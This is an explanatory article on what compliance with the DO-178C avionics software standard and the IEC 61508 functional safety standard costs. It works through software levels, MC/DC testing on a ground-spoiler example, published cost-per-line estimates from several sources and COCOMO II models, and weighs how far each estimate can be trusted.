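# What DO-178C and IEC 61508 Compliance Costs, and Why Industry Accepted It

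## What the two standards require and where the cost arises

DO-178C and IEC 61508 are technical standards for software and electronics whose failure can kill people. DO-178C covers software aboard civil aircraft. RTCA, an American non-profit standards body, publishes it jointly with its European counterpart, EUROCAE, which calls it ED-12C. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on an electrical, electronic or programmable system acting correctly when danger arises. An example is a controller that shuts a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. A company that follows either standard must pay for the work it requires and for keeping evidence that the work was done. People in these industries disagree about how much this costs and why companies agreed to pay for it.

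### Levels and objectives in DO-178C

The first DO-178 dates from 1982, DO-178B from 1992 and DO-178C from 2012. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) explains that authorities such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certify software only as part of an aircraft or engine. They accept DO-178C as one way, but not the only way, to show that the software is fit to fly.

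Engineers first work out what would happen if each function of the aircraft stopped, worked incorrectly or activated when it should not. The worst effect determines the software level.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives in DO-178C | Objectives in DO-178B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 71 | 66 |
| B | Hazardous: crew may lose control; serious or fatal injuries to a few | 69 | 65 |
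| C | Major: crew clearly less able to cope; physical distress | 62 | 57 |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 26 | 28 |
| E | No effect on safety | none | none |

An objective is something the project must show to be true, for instance that each requirement is verifiable. EASA, the European regulator, advises in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* that an applicant should satisfy every objective for its level and produce the records to demonstrate it. The DO-178C counts come from *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025), and Rapita Systems, a vendor of verification tools, gives the same four figures. The DO-178B counts come from Rushby.

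The number of objectives is a poor guide to cost. Level A has only two more than Level B, but one of them requires the most demanding test criterion in the document, and a single objective can mean a separate review for each of several thousand requirements. DO-178C raised the number of Level A objectives from 66 to 71, but this did not make Level A much harder. According to *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012), the committee that wrote DO-178C saw no need to make it harder and worked "without raising the bar". Some of the additions only spelled out duties that DO-178B had implied. Cost figures from DO-178B projects therefore remain a fair guide to DO-178C.

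The levels are based on failure rates. Regulators want a catastrophic failure condition to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour), a hazardous one no more than 10⁻⁷ per hour, and a major one no more than 10⁻⁵. Rushby gives one derivation of the first figure. A hundred aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulate about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, the rate for each condition must stay below about 10⁻⁹ per hour to make such an event unlikely in the life of the fleet.

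A billion hours is about 114,000 years, which is too long to test any program. DO-178C instead requires more evidence at the higher levels that the software is correct, meaning that it does what its requirements state. Rushby calls this a conundrum because it is not obvious how more evidence of correctness translates into a lower failure rate, and he found that the question had received little attention. A company that pays for compliance therefore gets evidence of correctness but no measured failure rate.

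### One requirement in a Level A project

An invented example shows where the work comes from. Ground spoilers are panels on an airliner's wing that rise after touchdown to reduce lift, so that the aircraft's weight settles on the wheels. If they rose in flight, the aircraft could crash, so the safety assessment in this example puts their control at Level A. The designers want the spoilers to extend only when there is weight on the wheels and either the wheels are spinning or the pilot has pulled the spoiler lever.

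The software team turns this into a high-level requirement, which describes what the software must do but not how. A reviewer then checks it against the seven objectives listed in *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025). The requirement must comply with the system requirements, be accurate and consistent, suit the target computer, be verifiable, conform to the project's standards, trace back to a system requirement, and use accurate algorithms.

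Engineers next write the low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to write code from. These specify, for example, how many milliseconds the weight sensor must read "on ground" before the software accepts the reading, and what happens if a signal drops out. One high-level requirement can easily produce half a dozen low-level ones, and each gets its own review. A programmer then writes the code, perhaps ten lines, and a reviewer compares it with the low-level requirements and the coding standard. Finally, engineers compile the program and load it into the actual flight hardware, which is the last of the four development steps that *A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards* (2014) describes.

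Testers write their tests from the requirements, not the code, because someone who derives tests from the code tends to take whatever it does as correct and cannot notice a requirement that the programmer forgot. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) give this reason in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, a guide by staff of NASA, the FAA, Boeing and the avionics maker Rockwell Collins. The tests must cover abnormal as well as normal inputs, and they too need review.

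In structural coverage analysis, a tool records which parts of the code run during the tests. If some code never ran, either a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code serves no requirement and must be removed. In each case, the team has to return to an earlier step. Trace records link every item to its neighbours, so an auditor can trace the spoiler requirement to the line of code, the test and the test result, or work backwards from the result. Quality assurance staff check that the team followed its own plans, and reviewers acting for the authority inspect the records at set stages of the project.

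The lower levels drop many of these steps:

| Step | Levels that need it |
|---|---|
| High-level requirements, with review | A, B, C, D |
| Low-level requirements, as evidence for the authority | A, B, C |
| Review of source code | A, B, C |
| Tests covering every high-level requirement | A, B, C, D |
| Tests covering every low-level requirement | A, B, C |
| Coverage of every statement | A, B, C |
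| Coverage of every decision | A, B |
| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | A |
| Check of machine code that does not trace to source code | A |
| Version control, archiving and quality assurance | A, B, C, D |

The main divide is therefore between Levels C and D. At Level D, the authority treats the software almost as a black box, and the developer does not have to show the source code. According to Pothon, the committee wanted companies to be able to use purchased products whose vendors will not release their source code.

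Independence raises the cost of compliance without adding a step. Where an objective applies "with independence", the person who verifies an item cannot be the person who made it, so a second engineer has to understand the spoiler logic well enough to find fault with it. Rapita Systems counts 33 such objectives at Level A, 21 at B, 8 at C and 5 at D. Other published tallies are three lower at every level, probably because they count the objectives differently. On either count, Level A has twelve more objectives with independence than Level B, which is a better indication of the extra labour than the two objectives it adds overall.

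### MC/DC on three conditions

MC/DC is one of several criteria for deciding when testing has exercised the code enough. A condition is a single true-or-false item, such as "weight on wheels". A decision is the whole expression that combines conditions and determines what the program does next. In the spoiler example, the decision is "A and (B or C)", where A is weight on wheels, B is wheels spinning and C is lever pulled.

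Three conditions have 2³ = 8 combinations of true and false. MC/DC does not demand all eight. It demands that, for each condition, two tests show the outcome changing when that condition alone changes. For *n* independent conditions this takes at least *n* + 1 tests, here four:

| Test | A: weight on wheels | B: wheels spinning | C: lever pulled | Spoilers extend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
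| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C, and the outcome changes in each pair.

The criteria for lower levels miss more errors. Statement coverage, which is enough for Level C, needs only test 1, because that test runs the line that extends the spoilers. Decision coverage, for Level B, needs one "yes" and one "no", so tests 1 and 2 suffice. But if a programmer forgot conditions B and C and let the spoilers extend on weight alone, the code would pass both tests but fail test 3.

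MC/DC needs far fewer tests than exhaustive testing as the number of inputs grows. In a tutorial exercise by Hayhurst and colleagues with 36 inputs, testing every combination at 100 tests a second would take almost 22 years, while MC/DC needs as few as 37 tests. Expressions that large exist in real avionics, but they are rare. The tutorial describes the Level A software of five airborne units, which contained some 20,000 logical expressions. About 81% of these had a single condition, for which MC/DC requires no more than decision coverage does, and about 1.5% had six or more conditions.

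On those numbers the extra tests look like a modest burden, but *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, by Hayhurst and Veerhusen, reports a survey in which many developers called the cost exorbitant. Part of the explanation may be the work of writing the requirements. Rushby points out that the tests must come from the requirements and still reach every branch of the code, so the requirements need essentially the same branching structure as the code. A team that wrote vague requirements will discover this late, when coverage falls short, and will have to rewrite them.

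### Safety integrity levels in IEC 61508

Until the 1980s, industrial safety systems ran on electromechanical relays, which engineers could inspect and understand. Programmable controllers worried them because a software fault could go undetected for years. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) traces IEC 61508 to the effort to use such controllers safely. The standard was published in 1998, and the current edition dates from 2010. Anyone who claims compliance must follow the first four of its seven parts. Railways, car makers and process plants have their own standards modelled on it.

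Its unit of account is the safety function, meaning the whole chain from sensor through controller to valve. A risk analysis decides how reliable the function has to be and assigns it one of four safety integrity levels (SILs):

| SIL | Probability of failure per demand (function needed less than once a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (needed more often or continuously) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
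| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

If the valve on the pressure tank is allowed to fail on one demand in 200, its probability of failure is 0.005 and the function falls in SIL 2. If the pressure rises too high once a year, the plant can expect the valve to fail about once in 200 years. SIL 4 is so strict that some industries rule it out as unrealistic, though many railway signalling functions meet it.

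IEC 61508 uses levels rather than a probability alone because the calculated probability leaves out some failures, above all systematic ones such as design and software errors, which do not wear in or wear out like hardware. The SIL therefore also sets how much care the developer must take. According to Lundteigen, SIL 3 places more and stricter demands on hardware architecture, software, working procedures and tools than SIL 1 does. For software, tables in Part 3 grade each technique, from kinds of testing to styles of design, as "recommended" or "highly recommended" at each SIL. MC/DC, for instance, is highly recommended at SIL 4. A developer may leave out a highly recommended technique, but then has to write down why and satisfy the assessor. This leaves more room for negotiation than the objectives of DO-178C, so two companies that both claim SIL 3 may have done rather different amounts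 of work.

The cost of IEC 61508 compliance is also spread across more parties and a longer period. A manufacturer develops a controller to the standard and usually has an outside body, such as exida or one of the German TÜV companies, certify it. A plant owner then buys the controller, builds it into a safety function, and tests that function and records its failures for the 10 to 30 years the plant runs. Some of the cost is hardware, because a higher SIL can require duplicate sensors or valves.

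### Four meanings of "the cost"

People who quote a cost for either standard may mean any of four things. Total development cost is everything the company spends to make the product. Verification effort is the part of development that goes into reviews, analyses and tests. Assurance cost is the extra amount the company spends because it must meet the standard and prove that it has. Fees are what the company pays the authority or a certification body.

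Verification spending, certification fees and assurance cost differ widely. Suppose, with invented figures, that a project costs $10 million, including $5 million for verification and $100,000 for certification fees, and that the company would have built the same product for $7 million without the standard. The assurance cost is then $3 million. It would be correct to report that verification took half the budget, that the standard added 43% to the cost, or that certification fees came to 1% of the budget. Only the assurance cost measures what compliance costs, but it doesn't appear in the company's accounts because it depends on what the project would have cost without the standard. Verification spending is a poor substitute because every serious software company tests its products.

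Certification fees vary more with the certifier than with the software. Rushby notes that European aviation authorities charge applicants for their services, while the FAA does not. Much of the FAA's oversight is carried out by Designated Engineering Representatives, engineers who are approved by the FAA but employed by the companies. An American manufacturer therefore pays for part of its own oversight through salaries rather than fees.

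Some of the assurance cost is nearly the same for a small program as for a large one. Umer lists five plans that a DO-178C project has to write before development begins, covering certification, development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance. The project also needs written standards for requirements, design and code, staff who know DO-178C, and evidence that it can trust any tool whose output nobody will check. The rest of the cost grows with the product. Reviews, tests and trace records increase with the number of requirements and lines of code, MC/DC work increases with the number of conditions, and duplicate hardware under IEC 61508 raises the cost of every unit sold. Late changes add to this, since altering one requirement means repeating much of the work described for the spoiler requirement. Because a large program spreads the fixed costs over more lines,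 the cost per line of a large flight-control program will tend to understate that of a small one.

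## Measured costs of airborne software at the highest levels

Most published costs for DO-178B and DO-178C software are estimates, and only one of the figures below is openly based on the effort of a single project. The most detailed estimates come from *Certification Cost Estimates for Future Communication Radio Platforms*, a 2009 study of flight-critical radios that Rockwell Collins wrote for EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management across Europe. *Cost of highly safety critical software* (Koopman, 2018) reproduced the study's chart of how many lines of code an engineer completes per day at each DO-178B level. The numbers look low because the day's work includes documents and tests as well as code.

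| Level | Lines per person-day | Cost per line at $1,000 a person-day |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 to 12 | $83 to $333 |
| B | 8 to 20 | $50 to $125 |
| C | 15 to 40 | $25 to $67 |
| D | 25 to 64 | $16 to $40 |

The last column divides the cost of an engineer's day by the number of lines completed. At an assumed $1,000 a day, a Level A engineer who completes 3 lines a day costs $333 a line, and one who completes 12 costs $83. The assumed rate is reasonable for the United States, where *The Cost of Firmware* (Ganssle, 2018) puts an experienced developer at about $200,000 a year with overheads, or $909 a day over 220 working days. At $1,000 a day, a Level A program of 10,000 lines would cost between $0.8 million and $3.3 million. At $1,500 a day, the per-line and program costs would both be 50% higher.

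### How far to trust the Rockwell Collins figures

The chart is labeled "industry experience" and lists no projects. *What is the Development Effort?*, a comparison of such estimates by the Swiss engineering company Solcept, notes that the study attributes other numbers to "industry established metrics" and "industry averages" without citing a source. Rockwell Collins was a large avionics maker with its own records, so its opinion carries weight, but readers cannot check it.

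The study also gives more than one estimate of how cost rises between levels. According to Solcept, another page lists increases of 54% and 43% for the two steps from Level D to Level B, which together make Level B about 2.2 times as expensive as Level D. On the chart, it is about 3.1 times as expensive, whether one compares the slow or the fast ends of the ranges. Koopman mentions that the study's other cost models are less pessimistic than the chart he chose.

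The ranges are probably wide more because developers differ in experience than because programs differ. Ganssle reports from the study that inexperienced developers cost perhaps 25% less than experienced ones but produce only a little more than a third as much. That ratio is close to the one at Levels B, C and D, where the bottom of each range is 38% to 40% of the top, but at Level A the bottom is only 25% of the top. If the bottom of the range describes beginners, $333 a line is somewhat too high, because beginners earn less. At $750 a day and 3 lines a day, a line costs $250. Productivity varies similarly among hardware engineers. *Estimating the effort and cost of a DO-254 program*, a Military & Aerospace Electronics article on the companion document for airborne electronics, describes highly experienced teams as several times more productive than novices.

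The Rockwell Collins chart has little outside confirmation. Koopman adds from his own experience that good teams can write up to 16 lines a day of solid embedded software that is important but not life-critical, a rate in the Level B range. A reader who works in air traffic control commented that the chart broadly matched what he had seen. Solcept's table, which gives 400 to 2,500 hours per thousand lines for Levels A and B together, is the same chart converted at eight hours a day, so it is not a second estimate. Twenty lines a day is 400 hours per thousand lines, and 3 lines a day is about 2,700, rounded to 2,500.

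### The conflict with Esterel's figure

Esterel Technologies, which sold a tool that generates avionics code from models, put the effort for 10,000 lines of Level B software at 16 person-years. At 220 days a year, that is 3,520 person-days, or about 2.8 lines per engineer per day, at a cost of $352 a line. The slowest Level B team on the Rockwell Collins chart completes almost three times as many lines a day, and the fastest seven times as many.

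Differences in scope could explain most of this gap. Ganssle notes that the Rockwell Collins figures cover only documentation, production and validation, and he thinks the cost probably doubles once the other engineering is included. He also cites an article that found the average developer spends only half of their working time on the project at hand, whereas the Rockwell Collins figures assume a full 40-hour week. Halving 8 to 20 lines a day for the missing activities gives 4 to 10, and halving again for the lost time gives 2 to 5, a range that includes Esterel's 2.8.

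Both halvings are rules of thumb, and other differences may matter as much. A program of 10,000 lines is small, so the fixed costs of compliance add a lot to the cost of each line. The two companies may also have counted lines differently. In a presentation on how it estimates software costs, Rockwell Collins (2010) counted logical lines, so a whole if-then-else statement was one line even though it can fill five on the screen. If the 2009 study used the same rule, the gap in physical lines would be even wider.

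The final number of lines also doesn't show how many the engineers wrote. In *Safety and commercial realities in an avionics application*, Kesseler and van de Sluis (1998) describe satellite software that their employer, the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory, wrote before it took on an avionics project. The first delivery had 16,000 lines. Engineers then added or changed about 8,000, and the finished program had 20,000. If a company divided its total effort by the final 20,000 lines, the effort per line would include the rewriting without showing it.

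### A Level A project in Brazil

The best evidence from a single project comes from a Brazilian study, *Safety Critical Software Effort Estimation using COCOMO II* (Pereira dos Santos and Goncalves Vieira Ferreira, 2018), which compared planned and actual effort on a real aeronautical project under DO-178C. The project involved Level A software for a fly-by-wire system, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. The company, identified by the pseudonym Harpia, worked on it from June 2013 to December 2017. It developed the control laws and failure handling, while an American supplier developed the software closest to the hardware.

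The project produced about 170,000 lines of code and took 1,780 person-months of 152 hours each. In eight-hour days, that is almost 34,000 person-days, or 5 lines per person-day, which is in the lower half of the Rockwell Collins range for Level A. At $1,000 per person-day, the total is about $34 million, or $200 a line, though the actual cost would have been lower because of Brazilian salaries.

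The figure is less precise than it looks. The published total of 270,560 hours is exactly 1,780 times 152, which suggests that someone counted the people on the project each month instead of adding up timesheets. The team also used a qualified code generator, and generated lines take less work than handwritten ones. A team writing everything by hand might have completed fewer than 5 lines a day. The project is still a useful check on the reconciliation with Esterel. Halving the Level A range twice would give 0.75 to 3 lines a day, and the Brazilian engineers did better than that over the whole project, from planning to certification.

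Harpia had planned for far less effort. It used COCOMO II, a general formula for estimating software projects that Barry Boehm and colleagues published in 2000. The formula raises the size of the program, in thousands of lines, to a power slightly above 1, so that doubling the size more than doubles the effort. It then multiplies the result by factors for such things as complexity and the skill of the team. For the expected 140,000 lines, the calculation was:

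2.94 × 140^1.1107 × 1.767 = 1,257 person-months

The published account gives the error in the effort estimate as 40%, but its own formula, which divides by actual effort, gives 29%. Actual effort exceeded the estimate by 523 person-months, or 42% of the estimate. The schedule slipped by much more, from an expected 30.6 months to 54.

Much of the overrun came from underestimating the size of the software, not from DO-178C. Harpia expected 140,000 lines and wrote 170,000. With the correct size, the same formula gives 1,559 person-months, which removes almost three-fifths of the gap. The remaining 221 person-months are 12% of the actual effort. The researchers also suggest that COCOMO II leaves out many of the activities that the 71 Level A objectives require.

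The calculation does give a rough idea of the assurance cost. COCOMO II makes some allowance for safety work. Harpia's engineers set the factor for required reliability at 1.26 and the factor for documentation at 1.23, which together raise the estimate by 55% over an average project. If all of the remaining gap was DO-178C work that the formula left out, the allowance should have been about 77%. These figures come from one project whose engineers chose the factors by judgement, so the result is only a plausible estimate of the assurance cost.

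### Where the often-repeated figures come from

A popular figure for the cost of creating software and compiling its certification evidence is $100 a line. Avionics' *DO-178C*, an article from about 2017, attributes the figure to Real-Time Innovations (RTI) and describes it as the approximate cost "in some cases". RTI sells communications software with the Level A evidence already prepared. The article's wording closely follows an RTI product announcement in Unmanned Systems Technology's *RTI’s New DO-178C Certification Package Will Reduce Cost of Certifying Unmanned Avionics* (2015), so the figure probably began as marketing.

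Coverity, which made a tool for finding errors in code, gave a similar range. Solcept quotes it as saying that DO-178 certification typically costs $25 to $100 a line, or $2.5 million to $10 million for 100,000 lines. As quoted, neither company's figure specifies a software level or a project. A hundred dollars a line is believable, since it falls within the Rockwell Collins ranges for both Level A and Level B, but it adds little support for those ranges.

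Ganssle gives the figure of $1,000 a line for the Space Shuttle's code but cites no source for it. He adds that the code had one bug per 400,000 lines. The $1,000 is not a DO-178 cost, because the Shuttle first flew in 1981, a year before the first DO-178 appeared, and NASA developed the software under its own rules. Ganssle puts Toyota's engine-control code even higher, at over $1,200 a line, but he gets that number by dividing a $1.2 billion federal fine by the number of lines. For ordinary firmware, the software built into devices, his own data give $20 to $40 a line from requirements to delivery. Compared with that, Level A software costs two to seventeen times as much, even before any correction for the narrower scope of the Rockwell Collins figures.

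Some people instead quote a total, such as $25 million to certify a single system. At the Level A prices in the first table, this would pay for 75,000 to 300,000 lines, so it could be right for a large flight-control system and far too high for a small display. The total is not a useful measure of cost without the number of lines and the level. Another quoted total is $4 billion for the 6.5 million lines of software on the Boeing 787, or $615 a line. This is almost twice the highest Level A figure from Rockwell Collins, although an airliner also carries a good deal of software at lower levels. If the total is accurate, it probably includes much more than writing and verifying code, such as building test rigs and integrating the systems.

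The table converts each figure to dollars per line at $1,000 a day where its source gave only effort.

| Figure | Source and date | Scope | Method | Dollars per line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 12 lines a day at Level A, 8 to 20 at B | Rockwell Collins for EUROCONTROL, 2009 | Documentation, production and validation | "Industry experience" | A: 83 to 333; B: 50 to 125 |
| 16 person-years per 10,000 lines | Esterel Technologies | Level B software; activities unclear | Tool vendor's estimate | 352 |
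| 1,780 person-months for 170,000 lines | Pereira dos Santos and Goncalves Vieira Ferreira, 2018 | One Level A project, planning to certification | Monthly headcount | About 200 |
| $100 a line | RTI, in Avionics, about 2017 | Software and certification evidence, "in some cases" | Vendor's statement | 100 |
| $25 to $100 a line | Coverity, quoted by Solcept | "DO-178 certification" | Vendor's statement | 25 to 100 |
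| $1,000 a line | Ganssle, 2018 | Space Shuttle, not under DO-178 | No source given | 1,000 |
| $25 million for a system | Often repeated | Level and size unclear | Unclear | Not calculable |
| $4 billion for 6.5 million lines | Often repeated | Boeing 787, several levels | Division of one total by another | 615 |

The dollar amounts are not adjusted for inflation, and the effort figures use the same day rate for every year and country. The Esterel and Brazilian figures describe different levels, so the higher Level B figure does not mean that Level B costs more.

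### Verification's share of the effort

Writing the code is a small part of the work at Level A. Aviation Week's *WHILE IT MIGHT TAKE ONLY ONE MAN-YEAR* gives one person-year for writing software that can meet Level A of DO-178B and 6 to 10 person-years for completing certification, depending on how well the engineers know the process. Writing therefore takes between 9% and 17% of the total, depending on whether the 6 to 10 person-years include the first one. The rest includes plans, detailed requirements and trace records as well as verification.

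The Brazilian project gives a better idea of verification effort. Its team grew from 7 people in planning and 12 in requirements to 40 in design, 45 in coding, 50 in integration and 55 in verification. The account doesn't give the exact length of each stage. If all six had lasted nine months, they would have used 1,881 person-months, close to the actual 1,780. On that assumption, integration and verification together took half the effort, and verification alone took about a quarter. That quarter leaves out some verification, since DO-178C also requires reviews of the requirements, design and code during the earlier stages. In COCOMO II's standard breakdown for an ordinary project, which Harpia used in its plan, integration and testing take 31% of the effort.

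The share at each level is harder to establish, but the Rockwell Collins chart allows an estimate. Suppose Level D, which requires little evidence below the high-level requirements, represents the basic work of producing a line of code. An experienced engineer completes 64 lines a day at Level D and 12 at Level A, so 12/64, or 19%, of the Level A effort is basic work, and the other 81% is work that Level D does not require. At the slow end of the chart's ranges, the share of extra work is 88%. The same calculation gives about 68% for Level B and 38% to 40% for Level C.

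These shares probably overstate the extra verification. They include the low-level requirements and other documents that Level D projects need not show to the authority. They also don't account for differences in difficulty, and a Level A flight-control program is usually harder to write than a Level D maintenance log. The other published factors give lower shares. Rockwell Collins's factor of 2.2 for the step from Level D to Level B makes the extra work 55% of a Level B project. Solcept also reports the consultant Vance Hilderman's estimate of only about 1.5 for the same step, which would make the extra work a third. The share rises with the level in all the estimates, but at different rates.

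A team can finish most of the programming and still have much of the work left, as an account from the Dutch laboratory shows. Kesseler and van de Sluis worked on a module that takes about 100 flight parameters from 10 sensors, checks them and passes them to the cockpit displays. Software for pitch, roll and heading was Level A, while software for long-term navigation data was Level D. The laboratory had planned separate teams for development and verification, but it put everyone on development because the customer was still changing the system requirements and wanted early versions to test with its displays.

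The team delivered four early versions and incorporated around 150 changes to the system requirements. By then the software had nearly all its functions, and pilots had tried it. But much of the documentation was missing, and the formal verification and all the MC/DC testing had yet to be done. Kesseler and van de Sluis expected verification to force changes to the software, with costly rework and a risk that some completed flight trials would no longer count. They could not tell whether the months gained in development would outweigh the delay in certification. However, the early versions exposed problems before certification, so the laboratory avoided certifying several versions in turn.

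Aviation Week's *What Is The Certification Tipping Point?* reports that certification costs across Rockwell Collins exceeded product development costs for the first time. It attributes this to the difficulty of getting approval in several countries and the growing number of connections between cockpit systems. These certification costs clearly cover more than software verification, so the report does not show that verification takes more than half the effort. The most defensible estimate for a complete Level A project is still about half, and it rests mainly on the work of one Brazilian team.

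### Why companies publish so little, and why vendors disagree

Avionics companies do collect cost data. Rockwell Collins described how one part of the company recorded the size and actual effort of its past programs and adjusted the COCOMO II formula until it reproduced them. It used the result to price bids and proposed changes, and stressed that the method took a lot of data. A competitor with the same records could predict the company's bids, and a customer could use them to negotiate a lower price. Harpia allowed publication only under an invented name, to protect its commercial interests and intellectual property.

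Some companies may have less cost data to publish than outsiders imagine. *Cost Prediction for V&V and Certification Processes* (Brancati, Pataricza and colleagues, 2015) found that expert judgement was still the most common way to estimate software cost in industry. A firm that prices a project by asking its senior engineers has less need to record lines of code, hours and software levels carefully. The authorities do not supply the missing figures, since their job is to determine whether the software meets its objectives. NASA did survey the industry about certification, and *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification* (Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues, 1999) reported the results.

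Vendors have published their own figures, which tend to suit what they sell. Companies such as Esterel, Coverity and RTI sell tools or ready-made packages that avoid some of the work, so they gain if customers believe the ordinary way is expensive, because the savings then look larger. Companies that sell training and advice gain more from reassurance, because a customer who thinks DO-178C is ruinously expensive may never start a project. AFuzion's *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits*, from the consultancy that Hilderman co-founded, compares the costs with the benefits and then corrects what it calls popular myths. Phaedrus Systems says that people often think DO-178B adds 50% to 200% to the cost of development, and then argues that the real figure is lower.

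Such estimates can differ widely. According to Solcept, Hilderman put the added cost of DO-178B at 25% to 40%, and Rockwell Collins replied in its 2009 study that the true increase was 75 to 150 percentage points higher, or 100% to 190%. Both compared DO-178B with software from companies at Level 2 or 3 of the Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), a five-level scale of how well an organisation manages its development, so different starting points do not explain the gap. Rockwell Collins was not neutral, since a manufacturer advising a public body on future radios had no reason to make certification look cheap.

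Academic papers can pass these estimates on. Dmitriev, Zafar and colleagues (2020), in *A Lean and Highly-automated Model-Based Software Development Process*, cite another source's estimate that Level C can add more than 150% to the cost of good consumer software, and use it to introduce a cheaper process of their own. An estimate can be right even if its source has an interest in the answer, and people who sell compliance work have seen more projects than most. But Hilderman's numbers and Rockwell Collins's differ by a factor of at least two and a half, and neither side has published the project records needed to resolve the difference.

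## Measured costs of IEC 61508 compliance

Less has been published on the cost of IEC 61508 compliance than on costs in aviation, and the published material includes no measured project like the Brazilian one. One reason is that the standard serves many industries. A railway signalling company, a gas detector maker and a refinery count costs differently, and many companies work to their own sector's version of the standard. No single authority approves the results, so no office holds records of all the projects.

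The maker of a component and the plant operator who buys it also pay separate parts of the cost, and the operator never learns what the maker spent. Solcept, which collected estimates for both IEC 61508 and DO-178C, says that little information is public. The available figures are a calculation from a cost model, some rules of thumb, and estimates by companies that sell safety products or advice. Several of these come from exida, which sells consulting and software as well as certification.

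### Pricing safety with COCOMO II

In *Processes for Software in Safety Critical Systems* (2001), Benediktsson, Hunter and McGettrick asked how well organised a company must be to write software for each SIL. They used the scale from 0 (incomplete) to 5 (continually improving) in ISO/IEC 15504, a standard for assessing software processes. Because IEC 61508 requires test specifications, review reports and a log of changes even at SIL 1, they concluded that SIL 1 takes planned and controlled work, which is level 2. They proposed level 3 for SIL 3 and level 4 for SIL 4, but described both pairings as postulates.

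They then turned to COCOMO II, the estimating formula that Harpia used in Brazil. With everything except reliability and maturity gathered into two constants, *a* and *b*, it reads:

person-months = *a* × RELY × Size^(*b* + 0.01 × PMAT)

Size is in thousands of lines of code. RELY is the reliability multiplier, which runs from 0.82 for software whose failure is a slight inconvenience to 1.26 for software whose failure endangers life, with 1 as the average. PMAT is a penalty for immaturity on the Capability Maturity Model (CMM), a forerunner of CMMI. It falls from 7.80 in the lower half of level 1 to 3.12 at level 3 and 0 at level 5. Because PMAT is in the exponent, immaturity adds proportionally more to the cost of large programs.

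For 100,000 lines, the maturity part of the formula is 100^0.078 = 1.432 at the bottom of level 1 and 100^0.0312 = 1.155 at level 3. Moving from one to the other cuts effort by about 19%. The top reliability rating adds 26%. The two nearly cancel:

1.26 × 1.155 / 1.432 ≈ 1.02

On this calculation, a company that climbs to level 3 can write life-critical software for about 2% more effort than it used to spend on ordinary software. The result depends on the size of the program:

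| Lines of code | Saving from bottom of level 1 to level 3 | Net change with the top reliability rating |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 13% more effort |
| 100,000 | 19% | 2% more effort |
| 1,000,000 | 28% | 9% less effort |

The 2% figure compares a disorganised company writing ordinary software with a well-organised one writing critical software, so it does not show that safety is almost free. A company already at level 3 pays the full 26%. The formula also omits whatever the first company spent on becoming better organised. The assurance cost implied by the model is therefore 2% or 26%, depending on whether the company would have improved without the standard.

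Many companies had not improved their processes. In trials of ISO/IEC 15504, assessors rated 31 engineering processes on projects whose failure could threaten lives, and only 36% reached level 3 or higher. Companies volunteered for the trials, so this figure may not be typical. Benediktsson and colleagues nevertheless concluded that current practice was inadequate for safety-critical software.

The formula has no term for SIL. It assigns the same value, 1.26, to any risk to human life, so SIL 3 and SIL 4 software cost the same in the model. Benediktsson and colleagues suggested extending the model. The formula also has no term for the evidence that an assessor demands. COCOMO II has a factor for documentation, but the formula includes it in *a*. Harpia set that factor at 1.23, and applying the same value to the example raises the 2% to 25%. The underlying data could not reflect the standard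 either, because the 112 projects used in a 1997 study of the maturity effect were all completed before the standard was published in 1998.

Ganssle (2012), in *The Cost of Quality*, reports a higher figure from a companion paper by Benediktsson, in which SIL 3 takes about 1.7 times the effort of an ordinary product. In that paper, too, a company at CMM level 4 can build SIL 3 software for no more than an immature company spends on ordinary software. In the formula above, greater maturity could offset a 70% increase only in a program of about 5 million lines, so the companion paper presumably includes other savings from maturity.

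### Rules of thumb and the case of Linux

Solcept estimates that SIL 1 and 2 take five times the effort of normal product development, and SIL 3 and 4 seven times, where "normal" means development with hardly any written requirements or reviews. It rates structured development at three times the normal effort, so the factors relative to structured development are 1.7 and 2.3. All these SIL factors apply only to the part of a product that performs the safety function, so Solcept advises keeping that part separate. Solcept derived them from aviation and automotive estimates, including the Rockwell Collins chart, so they are not independent evidence about IEC 61508.

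Around 2002, the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Ministry of Defence and Civil Aviation Authority wanted a model to forecast the cost of reaching a given level of confidence in a commercial operating system. Pierce carried out one of the first studies for them, *Preliminary assessment of Linux for safety related systems* (2002). He concluded that Linux would suit many SIL 1 and SIL 2 applications, that certification to SIL 3 might be possible, and that SIL 4 was unlikely. He also outlined a certification project with rough estimates of the effort, but these were forecasts for work the sponsors were still considering.

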